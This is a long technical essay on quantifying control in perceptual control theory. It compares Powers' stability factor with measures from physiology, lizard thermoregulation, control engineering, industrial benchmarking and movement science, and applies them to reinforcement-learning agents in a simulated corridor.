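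The reference may also be at a level the investigator doesn't expect. Marken describes someone who does nothing about another person's stand-offish behaviour, and so appears not to care how intimate they are. But this person may want little intimacy, and may start to resist if the other became enticing. Disturbances should therefore push the variable in both directions, and one failure to resist isn't enough to rule it out. No number of failures can show that a system has no purpose, since it may be controlling a variable that nobody has tested.

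Some controllers have a dead zone, a range of deviations that they don't correct. The "dual intervention point" model of body weight is of this type. As Müller and colleagues describe it, there are two set points, and between them weight merely settles. How such a controller scores depends on the size of the disturbance. Take one that ignores deviations of up to 50 units and prevents anything larger:

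| Standard deviation of the disturbance | S, do-nothing baseline |
|---|---|
| 25 | −0.04 |
| 100 | −1.3 |
| 500 | −9.3 |

The controller with a dead zone gets the same middle score as the cursor that stops at the edge of the screen, because the variable moves in exactly the same way. The two cases differ only in output, which starts when the deviation reaches 50 units in the first case and is absent in the second. Fixed noise in a controller can also make S improve with larger disturbances, but a noisy controller still responds to small disturbances on average, while one with a dead zone doesn't.

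A disturbance can also leave the controlled variable unchanged. Suppose a subject is keeping the first and fourth cursors level, and the experimenter adds 20 units to both. The gap between them doesn't change, so the subject doesn't move the handle. Both cursors move by the full 20 units, just as uncontrolled cursors would. The experimenter therefore has to disturb the cursors separately and work out beforehand how each disturbance should affect every candidate variable.

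Marken found a related problem in a reaction-time task. The participant moved a cursor to an upper target when it turned blue and to a lower one when it turned yellow. In one model, the colour triggered a movement. In the other, it set a reference value for the cursor's position, and the participant controlled that position. Each model explained 91% of the variance in the mouse movements, because nothing was disturbing the cursor. When Marken added a slow random disturbance to the cursor's position, the control model explained 87% and the trigger model 47%.

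### Comparing candidates

In his last experiment, Powers asked subjects to hold some aspect of the four-cursor display constant without saying which. Most were baffled at first, and some needed broad hints. At least 16 aspects were available, including four gaps between an odd and an even cursor, four straight lines through three cursors, and fixed angles formed by three cursors.

The aspect that a subject has chosen should have the most negative S, but the others won't all be at 0. Suppose the subject keeps the first three cursors in a line, and does it well enough for an S of −9. The cursors are evenly spaced across the screen, so the variable is

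C₁ − 2C₂ + C₃ = d₁ − 2d₂ + d₃ + 4h

With equally variable, independent disturbances, Powers' baseline gives these long-run scores:

| Candidate | S |
|---|---|
| Line through cursors 1, 2 and 3 | −9.0 |
| Gap between 1 and 2, or between 3 and 2 | −1.6 |
| Position of cursor 2 | −0.9 |
| Position of cursor 1 or 3 | −0.25 |
| Gap between 1 and 4, or between 3 and 4 | −0.2 |
| Position of cursor 4 | 0 |

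An investigator who tried only positions and gaps would get a best score of −1.6 and might report that the subject controls a gap clumsily. A practised subject ought to do much better, so a mediocre best score is a reason to look for more candidates. But a slightly wrong definition is very hard to detect. Multiplying C₂ by 1.9 instead of 2 changes S from −9.0 to −8.8, a difference far smaller than the error in any score from a one-minute run.

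Marken's *Control of Size* (2014), an online demonstration, shows how close two natural candidates can be. The player varies the width of a rectangle to keep its "size" equal to that of a circle while the computer varies the height. Size could mean area or perimeter. Suppose the player controls area, aiming for 10,000 square units, and the width wobbles with a standard deviation of 2 units. The scores below use the do-nothing baseline with the width fixed at 100, and assume that the height drifts evenly on a logarithmic scale:

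| Range of heights | S for area | S for perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 125 | −5.4 | −4.2 |
| 50 to 200 | −17 | −1.9 |

With the narrow range, the perimeter seems to be well controlled even though the player is ignoring it, because near a square, keeping the area constant also keeps the perimeter almost constant. Larger disturbances make the perimeter vary even when the area is held constant. Marken's demonstration reports the share of variance removed. On that measure, the narrow range gives 0.98 for area and 0.96 for perimeter. The demonstration also plots width against height, which gives a curve if the player controls area and a straight line if the player controls perimeter. Marken finds perimeter particularly hard to control, and if a player controls neither variable well, the scores won't show which one they were trying to control.

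### Distance or angle

Two candidates for the controlled variable can also have the same S. Marken studied such a case using a pursuit task, in which a target moves up and down and the participant uses a mouse to keep a cursor, displayed to one side, level with it. The obvious candidate is the vertical distance between target and cursor, t − c, but the participant might instead be controlling the angle of the line that joins them, arctan((t − c)/s), where s is their horizontal separation. When the distance is small compared with s, this angle is close to (t − c)/s. Dividing by s changes the expected and observed variances by the same factor, so S can't distinguish angle from distance.

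The participant can't affect the separation s, so the usual test, in which the person cancels a disturbance, doesn't apply to it. But the same distance makes a smaller angle when the target and cursor are further apart, so doubling s halves the loop gain of someone controlling the angle and doesn't change the loop gain of someone controlling the distance.

Marken tested two participants, one of whom has his initials. After practice, each did ten one-minute trials in random order, with an easy and a difficult target movement at each of five separations from 0 to 980 pixels (20 cm). He scored control as the negative logarithm of the ratio of the variance of t − c to the variance of the target. He then had two simulated controllers, one controlling distance and the other angle, track the same targets, and adjusted their gain and slowing to fit the participants' scores.

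Both participants and the angle model did worse as the separation grew, and the model's scores had an average R² (the squared correlation across separations) of .99 with the participants' scores. The distance model did about equally well at every separation, even improving slightly for one participant, and its average R² was .51. R² reflects only the pattern of the scores, not their level. The angle model controlled much better than the participants at every separation, and Marken had to add random noise of 3% of the output range to bring its performance down to theirs.

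The distance model might still hold if people control distance but see it less accurately across a wider gap. Marken gave the model a perceptual threshold, a dead zone around zero within which it didn't register deviations, and tuned the zone's width to each separation. With four tuned widths, the distance model matched the participants' scores as well as the angle model did with its single noise setting.

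The R² of .51 is therefore evidence only against a distance controller that sees equally well at all separations. The angle model is simpler because the decline follows from how it defines the variable, while the threshold model doesn't explain why the band widens. But simplicity is a fairly weak reason to choose between two models that fit equally well.

Stronger evidence came from the detailed cursor movements. The angle model with noise matched these movements better than the threshold model at all separations, especially the large ones. As the separation grew, people's cursors wandered more widely around the target, while the threshold model's cursor trailed it at a constant distance. The difference between the models gave t values of 3.37 and 2.76 for the two participants, each with four degrees of freedom (two-sided p of about 0.03 and 0.05), so the evidence is modest.

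Marken's rejection of the distance hypothesis goes too far. His results count against distance controllers with constant perception or with a tuned threshold. But if people controlled distance and responded more weakly in proportion to the separation, their movements would be almost identical to those of an angle controller. A better test would change the separation during a run while the participant holds the cursor 100 pixels above the target. If the separation shrinks from 500 pixels to 250, someone controlling the angle should let the gap shrink to 50 pixels, and someone controlling the distance should keep it at 100.

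A theory of catching was similarly revised to fit contrary data. It held that people chasing a ball move so that its path looks straight to them. Shaffer and colleagues tested this with dogs chasing Frisbees, whose flight is very irregular, and found that the path did not look straight from the dog's position. They then proposed that the dogs keep the path looking straight in segments. With enough segments, this could fit any path, much as a separately tuned threshold could fit any decline in tracking. Marken reports a later comparison in which people chased toy helicopters. A model that controlled the helicopter's apparent velocity explained 93% of the variance in their movements, and one that controlled its apparent acceleration explained 75%.

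### Blocking the sense

Blocking the sense through which a system would perceive the variable is the decisive check against passive stability and fixed limits on movement, because neither depends on perception. A ball in a bowl, for example, stays put in the dark. In the cardboard test by Powers, only covering the controlled cursor ended control, although the handle, the disturbances and the physics were the same throughout.

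For the more abstract variables, covering either cursor of a level pair should end control, as should covering any of three cursors that form a line. This shows which cursors the subject uses but not how the subject combines them. For example, the subject must see the same three cursors to keep them in a line or at a fixed angle, and the same rectangle to control its area or its perimeter. The investigator needs the scores to choose between such variables, and the cardboard to confirm that the subject has to see the variable to control it.

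Control can survive the blocking of a sensor the system uses, because the system may have two adequate senses. In such cases it is a mistake to conclude, as in Powers' eighth step, that the blocked sensor was the wrong one. Someone carrying a full cup can both see and feel it tilt, and may manage with closed eyes or numb fingers but not both. The investigator should therefore block the likely senses together as well as one at a time.

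Distorting a sense can be more informative than blocking it. Powers imagined a slowly oscillating prism between the screen and the subject's eyes. To keep the image steady, the subject would have to move the cursor on the screen.

Willett and colleagues found a natural example when they fitted a control model to the person keeping the knot over the dot. The model's pen positions were off by about 7% of the possible range when the reference value was exactly at the dot, and by 3% when it was 32 pixels to one side and 10 pixels off vertically. They concluded that the person was looking at the board from an angle and keeping the knot over the dot as seen from there. R² was .97 with either reference, so it would not have revealed the offset.

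### Reasons and levels

None of these methods shows why a system controls a variable. Willett and colleagues describe keeping the knot over the dot as a means of following the instructions, and pulling on the rubber band as a means of keeping the knot there. If the person had been trying to win a bet instead, the pens and the knot could have moved in the same way, and S would have been the same.

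Changes in a reference value can hint at the level above. In the reaction-time task, the reference for the cursor's position depended on its colour, which suggests that the participant was also controlling the relation between colour and position. An investigator could test that relation separately as a candidate. Another clue, from Powers, is that people can control one cursor's position without controlling its position relative to another, but they can't control the relative position without perceiving and varying individual positions. This puts relative position at a higher level.

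At each step upwards, a researcher finds another controlled variable and has to ask what that one is for. Higher goals are also harder to score, because variables such as the honesty of a conversation have no physical unit. Marken suggests using people's own ratings, and cites a study of self-image by Robertson and colleagues. They used cards with adjectives that described the participant, and disturbed the self-image with adjectives that did not.

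## Comparable measures in engineering, physiology and movement research

Engineers, physiologists, ecologists and movement scientists have their own measures of control. One is the stability factor under another name. Others omit something the stability factor requires, such as a record of the disturbance, or add something it lacks, such as a comparison with the best possible control.

### Blood pressure: correction divided by error

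Physiology textbooks define the gain of a control system as the correction it makes divided by the error that remains. The usual example, as in *Negative Feedback Nature of Most Control Systems* (2017), is the baroreceptor reflex, which uses pressure sensors in the arteries to steady blood pressure. In someone whose reflex isn't working, a large transfusion raises the pressure from 100 to 175 mm Hg. With the reflex working, the same transfusion raises it only to 125. The correction is −50 and the remaining error is +25, so the gain is −2.

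This equals the stability factor on the do-nothing baseline. If x₀ is the deviation without the reflex and x the deviation with it, then

gain = (x − x₀) / x = 1 − x₀/x

This is Powers' formula with single deviations in place of standard deviations. For the transfusion it gives 1 − 75/25 = −2, which corresponds to a loop gain G of 2. Powers' own baseline would give −2.6 for the same loop, so a textbook gain can be compared only with scores calculated from the do-nothing baseline.

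The physiologists' version needs only two readings rather than a long record, but it does not average out noise. If the pressure happened to be 5 mm Hg higher or lower at the second reading, the gain would be −1.5 or −2.75.

According to *Linear and nonlinear identification of the carotid sinus baroreflex* (2022), the reflex starts immediately but takes a few minutes to have its full effect, so an early reading would give a weaker gain. Unlike most psychologists, physiologists can study this directly by opening the loop, applying a randomly varying pressure to the sensors and recording how the nerves and arteries respond. Between 0.01 and 1 Hz, the nerves respond more strongly to faster changes and the arteries respond less strongly, so the nerves partly make up for the slowness of the arteries. Because the response varies with speed, a single gain of −2 can't describe it.

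### Lizards and copper models

Many lizards regulate their temperature by moving between sun and shade. Nobody can switch this behaviour off, so ecologists build the uncontrolled animal out of copper. The protocol comes from Hertz, Huey and Stevenson, in *Evaluating temperature regulation by field-active ectotherms* (1993), and it requires three sets of temperatures:

- the body temperatures of wild animals;
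- the temperatures that animals would have if they did not regulate, which researchers usually get from hollow copper models placed at random in the habitat;
- the range that the animals prefer, usually the middle half of the temperatures they choose in a laboratory enclosure with a warm end and a cold end.

Let d_b be the average distance of the animals' temperatures from the nearest edge of the preferred range, counting anything inside the range as zero, and let d_e be the same for the copper models. The effectiveness of temperature regulation is

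E = 1 − d_b/d_e

Blouin-Demers and Nadeau (2005) explain in *The Cost–Benefit Model of Thermoregulation Does Not Predict Lizard Thermoregulatory Behavior* that a perfect regulator scores 1, an animal that simply takes on the temperature of its surroundings scores 0, and an animal that avoids suitable places scores below 0.

If these distances are used in place of standard deviations, the equivalent stability factor is 1 − d_e/d_b, or 1 − 1/(1 − E). The conversion is approximate because E measures distance from a preferred range, while S measures spread around the animal's own mean. A lizard that kept a steady body temperature outside its preferred range could therefore score well on S but poorly on E.

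Pafilis, Adamopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Surviving on a Rock, but for How Long*, measured 62 male wall lizards on the Greek island of Milos and two windswept islets. Their figures give:

| Site | d_e (°C) | d_b (°C) | E | d_e − d_b (°C) | Approximate S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velopoula (islet) | 12.10 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 11.54 | −21 |
| Falconera (islet) | 7.19 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 6.97 | −32 |
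| Milos | 4.76 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 4.27 | −9 |

The fifth column is the difference, an index some ecologists prefer to E because very different habitats can produce the same E. Velopoula scores well above Falconera on the difference but slightly below it on E. The two indices measure different things, although Pafilis and colleagues take the difference as showing what E had masked. The difference is the number of degrees of deviation that the lizards' behaviour removed, so it can't exceed d_e. Even perfect regulators on Milos could score no more than 4.76, well below the lizards of either islet. The difference is a fair measure of how much regulating the animals did, but E is a better measure of how well they did it.

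Blouin-Demers and Nadeau used the difference to test the theory that lizards regulate less where regulating takes more effort. Across 20 species, d_b hardly rose with d_e. The slope was 0.17 after they allowed for kinship between species, compared with the slope of 1 expected for animals that don't regulate. If the slope is taken as the share of a disturbance left uncancelled, it implies a loop gain of about 5, though a comparison between species can't give the gain of any one animal.

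The baseline is a problem in the field as well as in the laboratory. Losos (2013), in *Lizards in an Evolutionary Tree*, describes Hertz's comparison of two species of anole, a group of small tree lizards, in Puerto Rico. *Anolis gundlachi* is often at its preferred temperature in lowland forest because the forest is at that temperature. Its locations there are no different from those of randomly placed models. In high-elevation forest it is much colder than it prefers. *Anolis cristatellus* basks more in January and at higher elevations, and its average temperature changes little. Season and elevation acted as disturbances, and only *A. cristatellus* opposed them.

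The result also depends on where the models are placed. A South American lizard, *Anolis nitens*, avoids basking and is no warmer than the air or ground at the spots it uses, but those spots are 1 to 3 °C warmer than random ones. It therefore counts as a regulator when the models are placed at random, but would not if they were placed where the lizards sit.

A copper model also warms up faster than a large animal, so an investigator could easily mistake the effect of the animal's bulk for temperature control. Even a can of beer can appear to regulate its temperature if the baseline ignores how slowly it heats. *Evaluating thermoregulation in reptiles* (2004) therefore derives corrections for larger reptiles, based on body mass and on how fast the animal moves between warm and cool places.

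### Sensitivity: a score for each frequency

Control engineers seldom settle for one number, because a controller that cancels slow disturbances may do nothing about fast ones. They use the sensitivity function, which Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, define as the response of the controlled variable to a disturbance when the loop is closed. Its size at frequency f is

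sensitivity(f) = 1 / |1 + L(f)|

L(f) is the loop transfer function, which gives the strength and timing of the signal after one trip round the loop. For a very slow disturbance, L is the loop gain G, and the sensitivity is 1/(1 + G). Engineers write the sensitivity function as S, the same letter Powers used for the stability factor, but better control makes the sensitivity smaller and moves Powers' score further from zero. On the do-nothing baseline, the stability factor at a single frequency is 1 − 1/sensitivity.

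Take the simulated hand that moves at 4 units per second for every unit of error, and suppose that it also reacts 0.2 seconds late:

| Frequency of disturbance (Hz) | Sensitivity | S at that frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | −31 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −5.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −2.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | +0.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.1 |

For a whole record without noise, the observed variance is the disturbance's variance multiplied by the average squared sensitivity, weighted by how much of the disturbance's variance lies at each frequency. A disturbance spread evenly up to 0.2 Hz gives an overall S of −4.4. If 1% of the disturbance's variance is instead a flutter at 1 Hz, S weakens to −2.4, which still looks like fairly good control. But 60% of the cursor's remaining variance is now flutter, and the person's hand movements have more than doubled the flutter's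 amplitude. The overall S doesn't show that the person would do better not to respond to the flutter.

If the disturbance is a sum of sine waves, like Elkind's, an experimenter can measure sensitivity at each frequency by dividing the wave's amplitude in the cursor's record by its amplitude in the disturbance. In a long run, the person's own noise hardly affects the result because little of it falls at exactly those frequencies.

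The amplification in the lower half of the table is the price of the suppression in the upper half. Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, trace this result to work by Hendrik Bode in the 1940s. Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, states it as

∫ ln(sensitivity) dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards and ω is the frequency in radians per second. The logarithm is negative where the loop suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must be equal. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing the sensitivity down in one place makes it rise in another. It applies to any linear loop that is stable when open and whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies. A delay in the loop has the same effect, and without its 0.2 seconds the simulated hand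 would not amplify any frequency.

If a loop suppresses all disturbances below 0.2 Hz tenfold, the suppression has an area of 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46 on a scale in hertz. The loop could balance this by doubling every disturbance in a band 0.66 Hz wide. In principle, it could also spread the amplification so thinly over high frequencies that it would be unnoticeable, but a long delay rules this out. Schuster shows that even an ideal controller, designed for sudden changes and with no limit on how strongly it acts, stops helping at a frequency of about one sixth of the reciprocal of the delay. For a delay of 0.2 seconds, this is 0.83 Hz. Elkind's trained subjects, whose S rose from −1.8 to −0.2 as the cutoff went from 0.64 to 0.96 Hz, were therefore not far from a limit that practice could not remove.

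If the controlled object is unstable by itself, like a rod balanced on a hand, the area of amplification must exceed the area of suppression. Schuster's example is a rod with a tenth of the hand's mass, balanced by a controller that observes only the hand's position. Any such controller must amplify disturbances at least 42 times at some frequency, so S there is at least +0.98. Seron and colleagues find a similar difficulty when the angle of a balanced pendulum is estimated from the position of its carriage, with an unavoidable peak of 40 decibels, a factor of 100. They advise measuring the angle directly. A poor score may therefore result from what the system can sense, in which case better use of the same sensor won't fix it.

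Engineers also use a second function, the complementary sensitivity, which describes how far the variable follows errors in the sensor. At every frequency the two functions add up to 1 as complex numbers, though their magnitudes may not, so a loop can't be insensitive to both disturbances and sensor errors at the same frequency. With a loop gain of 33, the controlled variable follows 97% of any slow drift in the sensor. If a thermostat with this loop gain had a sensor that read 1 °C too low, the room would be 0.97 °C too warm, but S would not change.

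### The best variance any controller could reach

In 1989 the chemical engineer Thomas Harris (not the Harris who studied nonsense correlations) proposed comparing a controller's performance with the best control possible. This helps a factory manager decide whether the controller needs retuning, for which a comparison with no control is of little use. *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, by Harris and Seppala, reviews the work that followed.

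Suppose that a correction takes b time steps to have any effect. Whatever has struck the process in the last b steps is then beyond the controller's reach, and the best it can do is to cancel everything older. The smallest possible variance is

σ²_min = (1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ²_{b−1}) × σ_a²

where σ_a² is the variance of the random shock that arrives at each step and ψ_j is the fraction of a shock that is still present j steps later. The minimum-variance benchmark is σ²_min divided by the observed variance, so 1 is the best score. Harris and Seppala use the inverse of this ratio, and also 1 minus the ratio, on which 0 is best.

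Take two machines, each with a delay of three steps and shocks of variance 1. In machine A, 90% of the disturbance carries over from one step to the next, and in machine B, 99%:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance without control | 5.3 | 50 |
| Smallest possible variance | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Observed variance | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| S, do-nothing baseline | −0.32 | −1.5 |
| Best possible S | −0.46 | −3.1 |
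| Benchmark ratio | 0.82 | 0.37 |

Machine B has the better stability factor and much more room for improvement. The two scores are linked by

benchmark ratio = ((1 − S) / (1 − best S))²

with S on the do-nothing baseline.

The benchmark is popular in industry because it doesn't need a record of the disturbance. No linear feedback controller can alter the first b terms of the response to a shock, so an engineer who knows the delay can estimate them by fitting a time-series model to the variable's ordinary operating record. A simpler check is to measure how the variable correlates with its own earlier values. If the delay is three steps and control is as good as possible, values three or more steps apart should be uncorrelated, because the controller could have predicted and removed any lasting pattern.

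This also means the benchmark can't show whether a variable is under control. If each shock vanishes after one step, no correction can arrive in time, so the best policy is to do nothing. An uncontrolled variable then gets a perfect benchmark ratio of 1, even though its stability factor S is 0.

The bound can also be too demanding. Some processes respond in the wrong direction at first, which raises the smallest variance that a stable controller can reach, and some valves can't move as far or as fast as the formula requires. Harris and Seppala describe a less strict benchmark in which the engineer chooses how quickly deviations should die away. They recommend replacing the observed variance with the mean square error, so that the score includes any constant offset from the target, but this again requires knowing the reference value. If the ratio is near 1 and the product still varies too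 much, only a change to the process, such as a shorter delay, will help.

### Joint variation that makes no difference

A person pointing at a target can put the fingertip in the same place with many combinations of shoulder, elbow and wrist angles. Movement researchers use this flexibility in the uncontrolled-manifold method. They record many repetitions of a movement, choose a candidate for the controlled variable, and split the variation in joint angles into a part that leaves the candidate unchanged (V_UCM) and a part that changes it (V_ORT). Both are variances per degree of freedom, and a ratio V_UCM/V_ORT well above 1 suggests that the candidate is controlled.

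Two fingers pressing on a scale are the simplest case. Suppose each finger's force has a standard deviation of 1 newton across repetitions, and the two forces have a correlation of −0.8. Then V_UCM is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, V_ORT is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the ratio is 9.

For two elements whose effects add, the ratio converts exactly into Powers' score on the independent-action baseline:

S = 1 − √((1 + ratio)/2)

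The fingers score −1.2. In the invented tracking run, with handle and disturbance as the two elements, the ratio is 195 and S is −8.9, as before. Both measures show whether the parts' variations cancel out.

In the doctoral thesis *Learning to Balance an Inverted Pendulum at the Fingertip* (Cluff, 2011), people learned to balance a stick. With training they balanced it for longer, and they mainly reduced the joint variation that would have upset it. They had little reason to remove the rest, which was harmless. The stability factor S for the stick itself would be hard to interpret on the do-nothing baseline, because an uncontrolled stick falls over.

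The method needs no applied disturbance, and one set of recordings can test many candidates. When people stand up from a chair, it identifies the position of the body's centre of mass as controlled, and to a lesser degree the horizontal position of the head, but not the head's height. The method relies on several assumptions. The researcher needs an accurate model of how each joint moves the candidate variable. The person must also intend the same movement every time, or changes in the reference value will count as errors.

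A less obvious assumption is that without control the joints would vary equally in every direction. Suppose the wrist varies by 3° and the shoulder by 1°, independently, and the shoulder moves the hand three times as far per degree. The ratio is then 4.6, although nothing coordinates the joints and S on Powers' baseline is 0. Pairing the wrist angles from some repetitions with the shoulder angles from others would show that the ratio doesn't come from coordination, because it would still be about 4.6.

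Even genuine coordination can occur without feedback. The brain could command a fixed total force but divide it differently between two fingers each time. The two forces would then be negatively correlated even if neither finger responded to the other. To check for feedback, an experimenter has to push one finger and see whether the other compensates, as in Powers' test.

### Choosing a measure

The choice depends mostly on what the investigator can record or assume:

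| Measure | Disturbance record | Model of no control | Known reference value | Best-possible controller | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability factor | Yes | Yes, either baseline | No, but it must stay fixed | No | Finding out whether and how strongly a system controls a variable |
| Physiological gain | No, one push is enough | Yes, the same push with the system off | Yes, the normal level | No | A reflex that an experimenter can disable |
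| Temperature-regulation effectiveness | No | Yes, copper models | Yes, the preferred range | No | Animals in their natural surroundings |
| Sensitivity function | Yes, covering many frequencies | Yes, the disturbance's own effect | No, but it must stay fixed | No | Finding the speeds at which control fails |
| Minimum-variance benchmark | No | No | Only if offsets count | Yes, worked out from the delay | Deciding whether a known controller can improve |
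| Uncontrolled-manifold ratio | No | Yes, equal variation in all directions | No, but it must be the same each time | No | Bodies with more joints than the task needs |

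## Applying the measures to agents with random, discrete actions

In the tracking task Powers used, a person could put the handle anywhere, and the cursor went back as soon as the handle did. A trained agent can usually take only a few actions, such as left, stay and right. It chooses among them at random according to its policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. The effects of its actions often accumulate, because the agent does not move back by itself after a step to the left. Its runs, called episodes, stop at a time limit or when the agent fails. But a simulator can repeat a run any number of times, with the same random numbers and with or without the agent.

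### An agent in a corridor

An agent moves along a long corridor of numbered cells, with the target at cell 0. On each step, if the agent is off target, it moves one cell towards the target with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. If it is on target, it stays there. The simulator then pushes the agent one cell to the right with probability 0.1, one cell to the left with probability 0.1, or not at all. The investigator records the position after the push.

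The controlled variable is the agent's position, and its variance depends on how much time the agent spends at each distance from the target. From distance 0, a push moves the agent to distance 1 with probability 0.2. From distance 1, it returns to the target with probability 0.73, either by stepping back and receiving no push (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or by staying and being pushed toward the target (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). It moves to distance 2 only if it stays and is pushed away from the target, which has probability 0.01. From distance 2, it moves to distance 1 with probability 0.73 and straight to the target with probability 0.09.

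Over a long run, the agent must move outwards past any point as often as it moves back. If q₀, q₁ and q₂ are the shares of time at distances 0, 1 and 2, then

0.2 q₀ = 0.73 q₁ + 0.09 q₂

0.01 q₁ = 0.82 q₂

The agent is further out than that on only about three steps in 100,000, so the three shares add up to almost exactly 1. This gives q₀ = 0.783, q₁ = 0.214 and q₂ = 0.0026. The observed variance, which is the average squared distance from the target, is 0.214 + 4 × 0.0026, or about 0.225.

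### Longer runs give stronger scores

Without the agent's corrections, the pushes add up. Each push has a variance of 0.2, so after t steps the position of an idle agent has a variance of 0.2t. The average over a run of 100 steps is 0.2 × 50.5 = 10.1, and the stability factor on the do-nothing baseline is

S = 1 − √(10.1 / 0.225) = −5.7

Over 1,000 steps the average idle variance is 100.1 and S is −20, although the agent hasn't changed at all. The same calculation for other agents gives:

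| Chance of stepping back when off target | Observed variance | S, 100 steps | S, 1,000 steps | Best achievable variance / observed variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.444 | −3.8 | −14 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | −5.7 | −20 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.200 | −6.1 | −21 | 1 |

The mediocre agent in the first row gets a far better score over 1,000 steps than the perfect agent gets over 100, so a score is hard to interpret without its run length. 1 − S grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it can be converted from one run length to another if the original length is known.

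The last column, the minimum-variance benchmark that chemical engineers use, avoids the problem because it doesn't change with run length for any agent that holds its position. The best possible agent always steps back, but it can't undo a push until the next step, so its variance is 0.2. In a small simulated task, dynamic programming can find the best policy by working out the best action in every state. In larger tasks, the investigator needs a strong reference controller. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated industrial processes, runs an "oracle" controller and the trained agents through the same disturbances, such as a jump in a reactor's inlet temperature from 350 to 363 K. If the reference controller isn't quite the best possible, a good agent can score above 1.

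It is worth reporting S as well, since the benchmark alone can't show whether the agent controls anything.

The value of S also depends on how the variance is averaged. The 10.1 is an average over many runs, measured from one centre that all the runs share. Calculating the variance of each idle run about its own mean gives only 3.3, because each run's mean shifts as the agent drifts. S is then −2.9 over 100 steps. If every run has the same reference value, the investigator should pool the runs before subtracting the mean.

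A real corridor has walls at its ends. If they are 10 cells either side of the target, an idle agent eventually spends equal time in all 21 cells, which gives a variance of 36.7. S settles at about −12 after several thousand steps, and from then on it depends on the length of the corridor rather than the length of the run.

Episodes that end on failure cause more trouble. Suppose the simulator stops an episode when the agent is 5 cells from the target. An idle agent lasts 125 steps on average. Only episodes that are still running contribute positions, so the idle variance never rises above about 4.6, and S can't be stronger than −3.5 however long the time limit. Stopping at failure removes the positions that would show what happens without control. The investigator should switch this rule off for the test if possible, or else report how long the episodes lasted with and without the agent.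 *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a study of how researchers test agents on Atari games, found that some researchers ended training episodes when the player lost a life and others when the game was over. It recommends ending them only when the game is over.

### Choosing what to compare the agent with

A simulator can produce several baselines that are hard or impossible to get with a living subject. For the agent that steps back with probability 0.9, over 100 steps, they give:

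| Baseline | Expected variance | S | Use it to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action for the whole run | 10.1 | −5.7 | how much steadier the variable is because of the agent |
| No action on the latest step only | 0.425 | −0.4 | whether each action helps at the moment the agent takes it |
| Random actions | 43.8 | −13 | whether the agent does better than an untrained one |
| The agent's recorded actions, replayed against new pushes | 20 | −8.4 | whether the agent responds to the pushes it actually meets |

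The first row requires an action that amounts to doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes such an action as a baseline for measuring an agent's side effects, and gives it the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. In the corridor, staying put is such an action, but other environments may not have one. In SafeLife, a grid world with patterns that grow and die by themselves, the agent freezes the cells around it even when idle, so removing the agent and leaving it idle are two different baselines.

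Because the pushes are random, the outcome with an idle agent is a distribution. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) estimates it from 1,000 successive states of a single run without the agent's actions. This works because patterns in SafeLife soon settle down or keep regrowing in much the same way. It would fail in the corridor, where an idle agent wanders further and further, so the baseline there needs many separate idle runs. The average squared distance in one idle run of 100 steps has a mean of 10.1 and a standard deviation of about 12, so it takes about 1,000 runs to estimate the baseline to within 4%.

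The second row follows the stepwise baseline that Krakovna and colleagues recommend for side effects. The investigator calculates what one idle step would do from wherever the agent is. That step would add 0.2 to the variance, bringing the expected variance to 0.425. The result doesn't depend on run length, but even a perfect agent gets only −0.41, because one idle step adds little variance. In the corridor, the result gives the same information as the benchmark ratio, because the expected variance divided by the observed variance is always 1 plus that ratio. Wainwright and Eckersley warn about this baseline when idleness is dangerous, as for a driver whose least disruptive choice, by this measure, is to let go of the wheel.

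Using random actions as the baseline makes control look stronger. An agent that chooses left, stay and right equally often adds a variance of 0.67 on each step, more than three times what the pushes add. Most of the expected variance therefore comes from the imaginary agent's own moves, which is why S is as strong as −13. Comparison with this baseline can show that training had some effect, but it is a poor measure of the strength of control.

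The fourth row corresponds to Powers' independent-action baseline. The agent repeats the steps it took before, but the simulator draws new pushes, so the steps no longer match the pushes. The expected variance is about twice that of the idle agent, so 1 − S is about 40% larger than on the do-nothing baseline, as it was for the invented tracking run. Replaying one run against 999 new sets of pushes also gives the significance test that Harris recommends for smooth records.

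Powers added the variances of handle and disturbance. The same method works here only if the investigator first sums the actions and the pushes over time. Adding the variance of single actions (0.195) to that of single pushes (0.2) gives an S of −0.3, which makes a nearly perfect agent appear to control poorly.

### New pushes and repeated pushes

The pushes in a test must be ones the agent hasn't met in training, because otherwise it could do well by memorising a sequence of moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* demonstrates this with the Brute, a program that exploits the fact that the original Atari simulator always responded identically to the same moves. The Brute scored 6,909 on the game *Asterix*, against 3,501 for DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen. When the simulator was changed to repeat the previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying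 out the new one, the Brute's score fell to 308 and DQN's only to 3,123.

These "sticky actions" are good for exposing memorised play but are a poor disturbance for measuring gain, because the error they introduce depends on the agent's previous action and so isn't independent of the agent's choices.

A disturbance should also act on the variable itself. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) compares noise, steps and impulses of increasing size, applied to the movement of a simulated cart and pole, to the agent's actions and to its observations. Only the disturbances to the movement push the variable directly. Noise in the observations is a sensor error, and a good controller will follow it. If the corridor agent is on the target but is told it is at cell 1, it will step to cell −1. False observations are useful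 for finding out what the agent senses, but the resulting variance doesn't measure how well it resists pushes.

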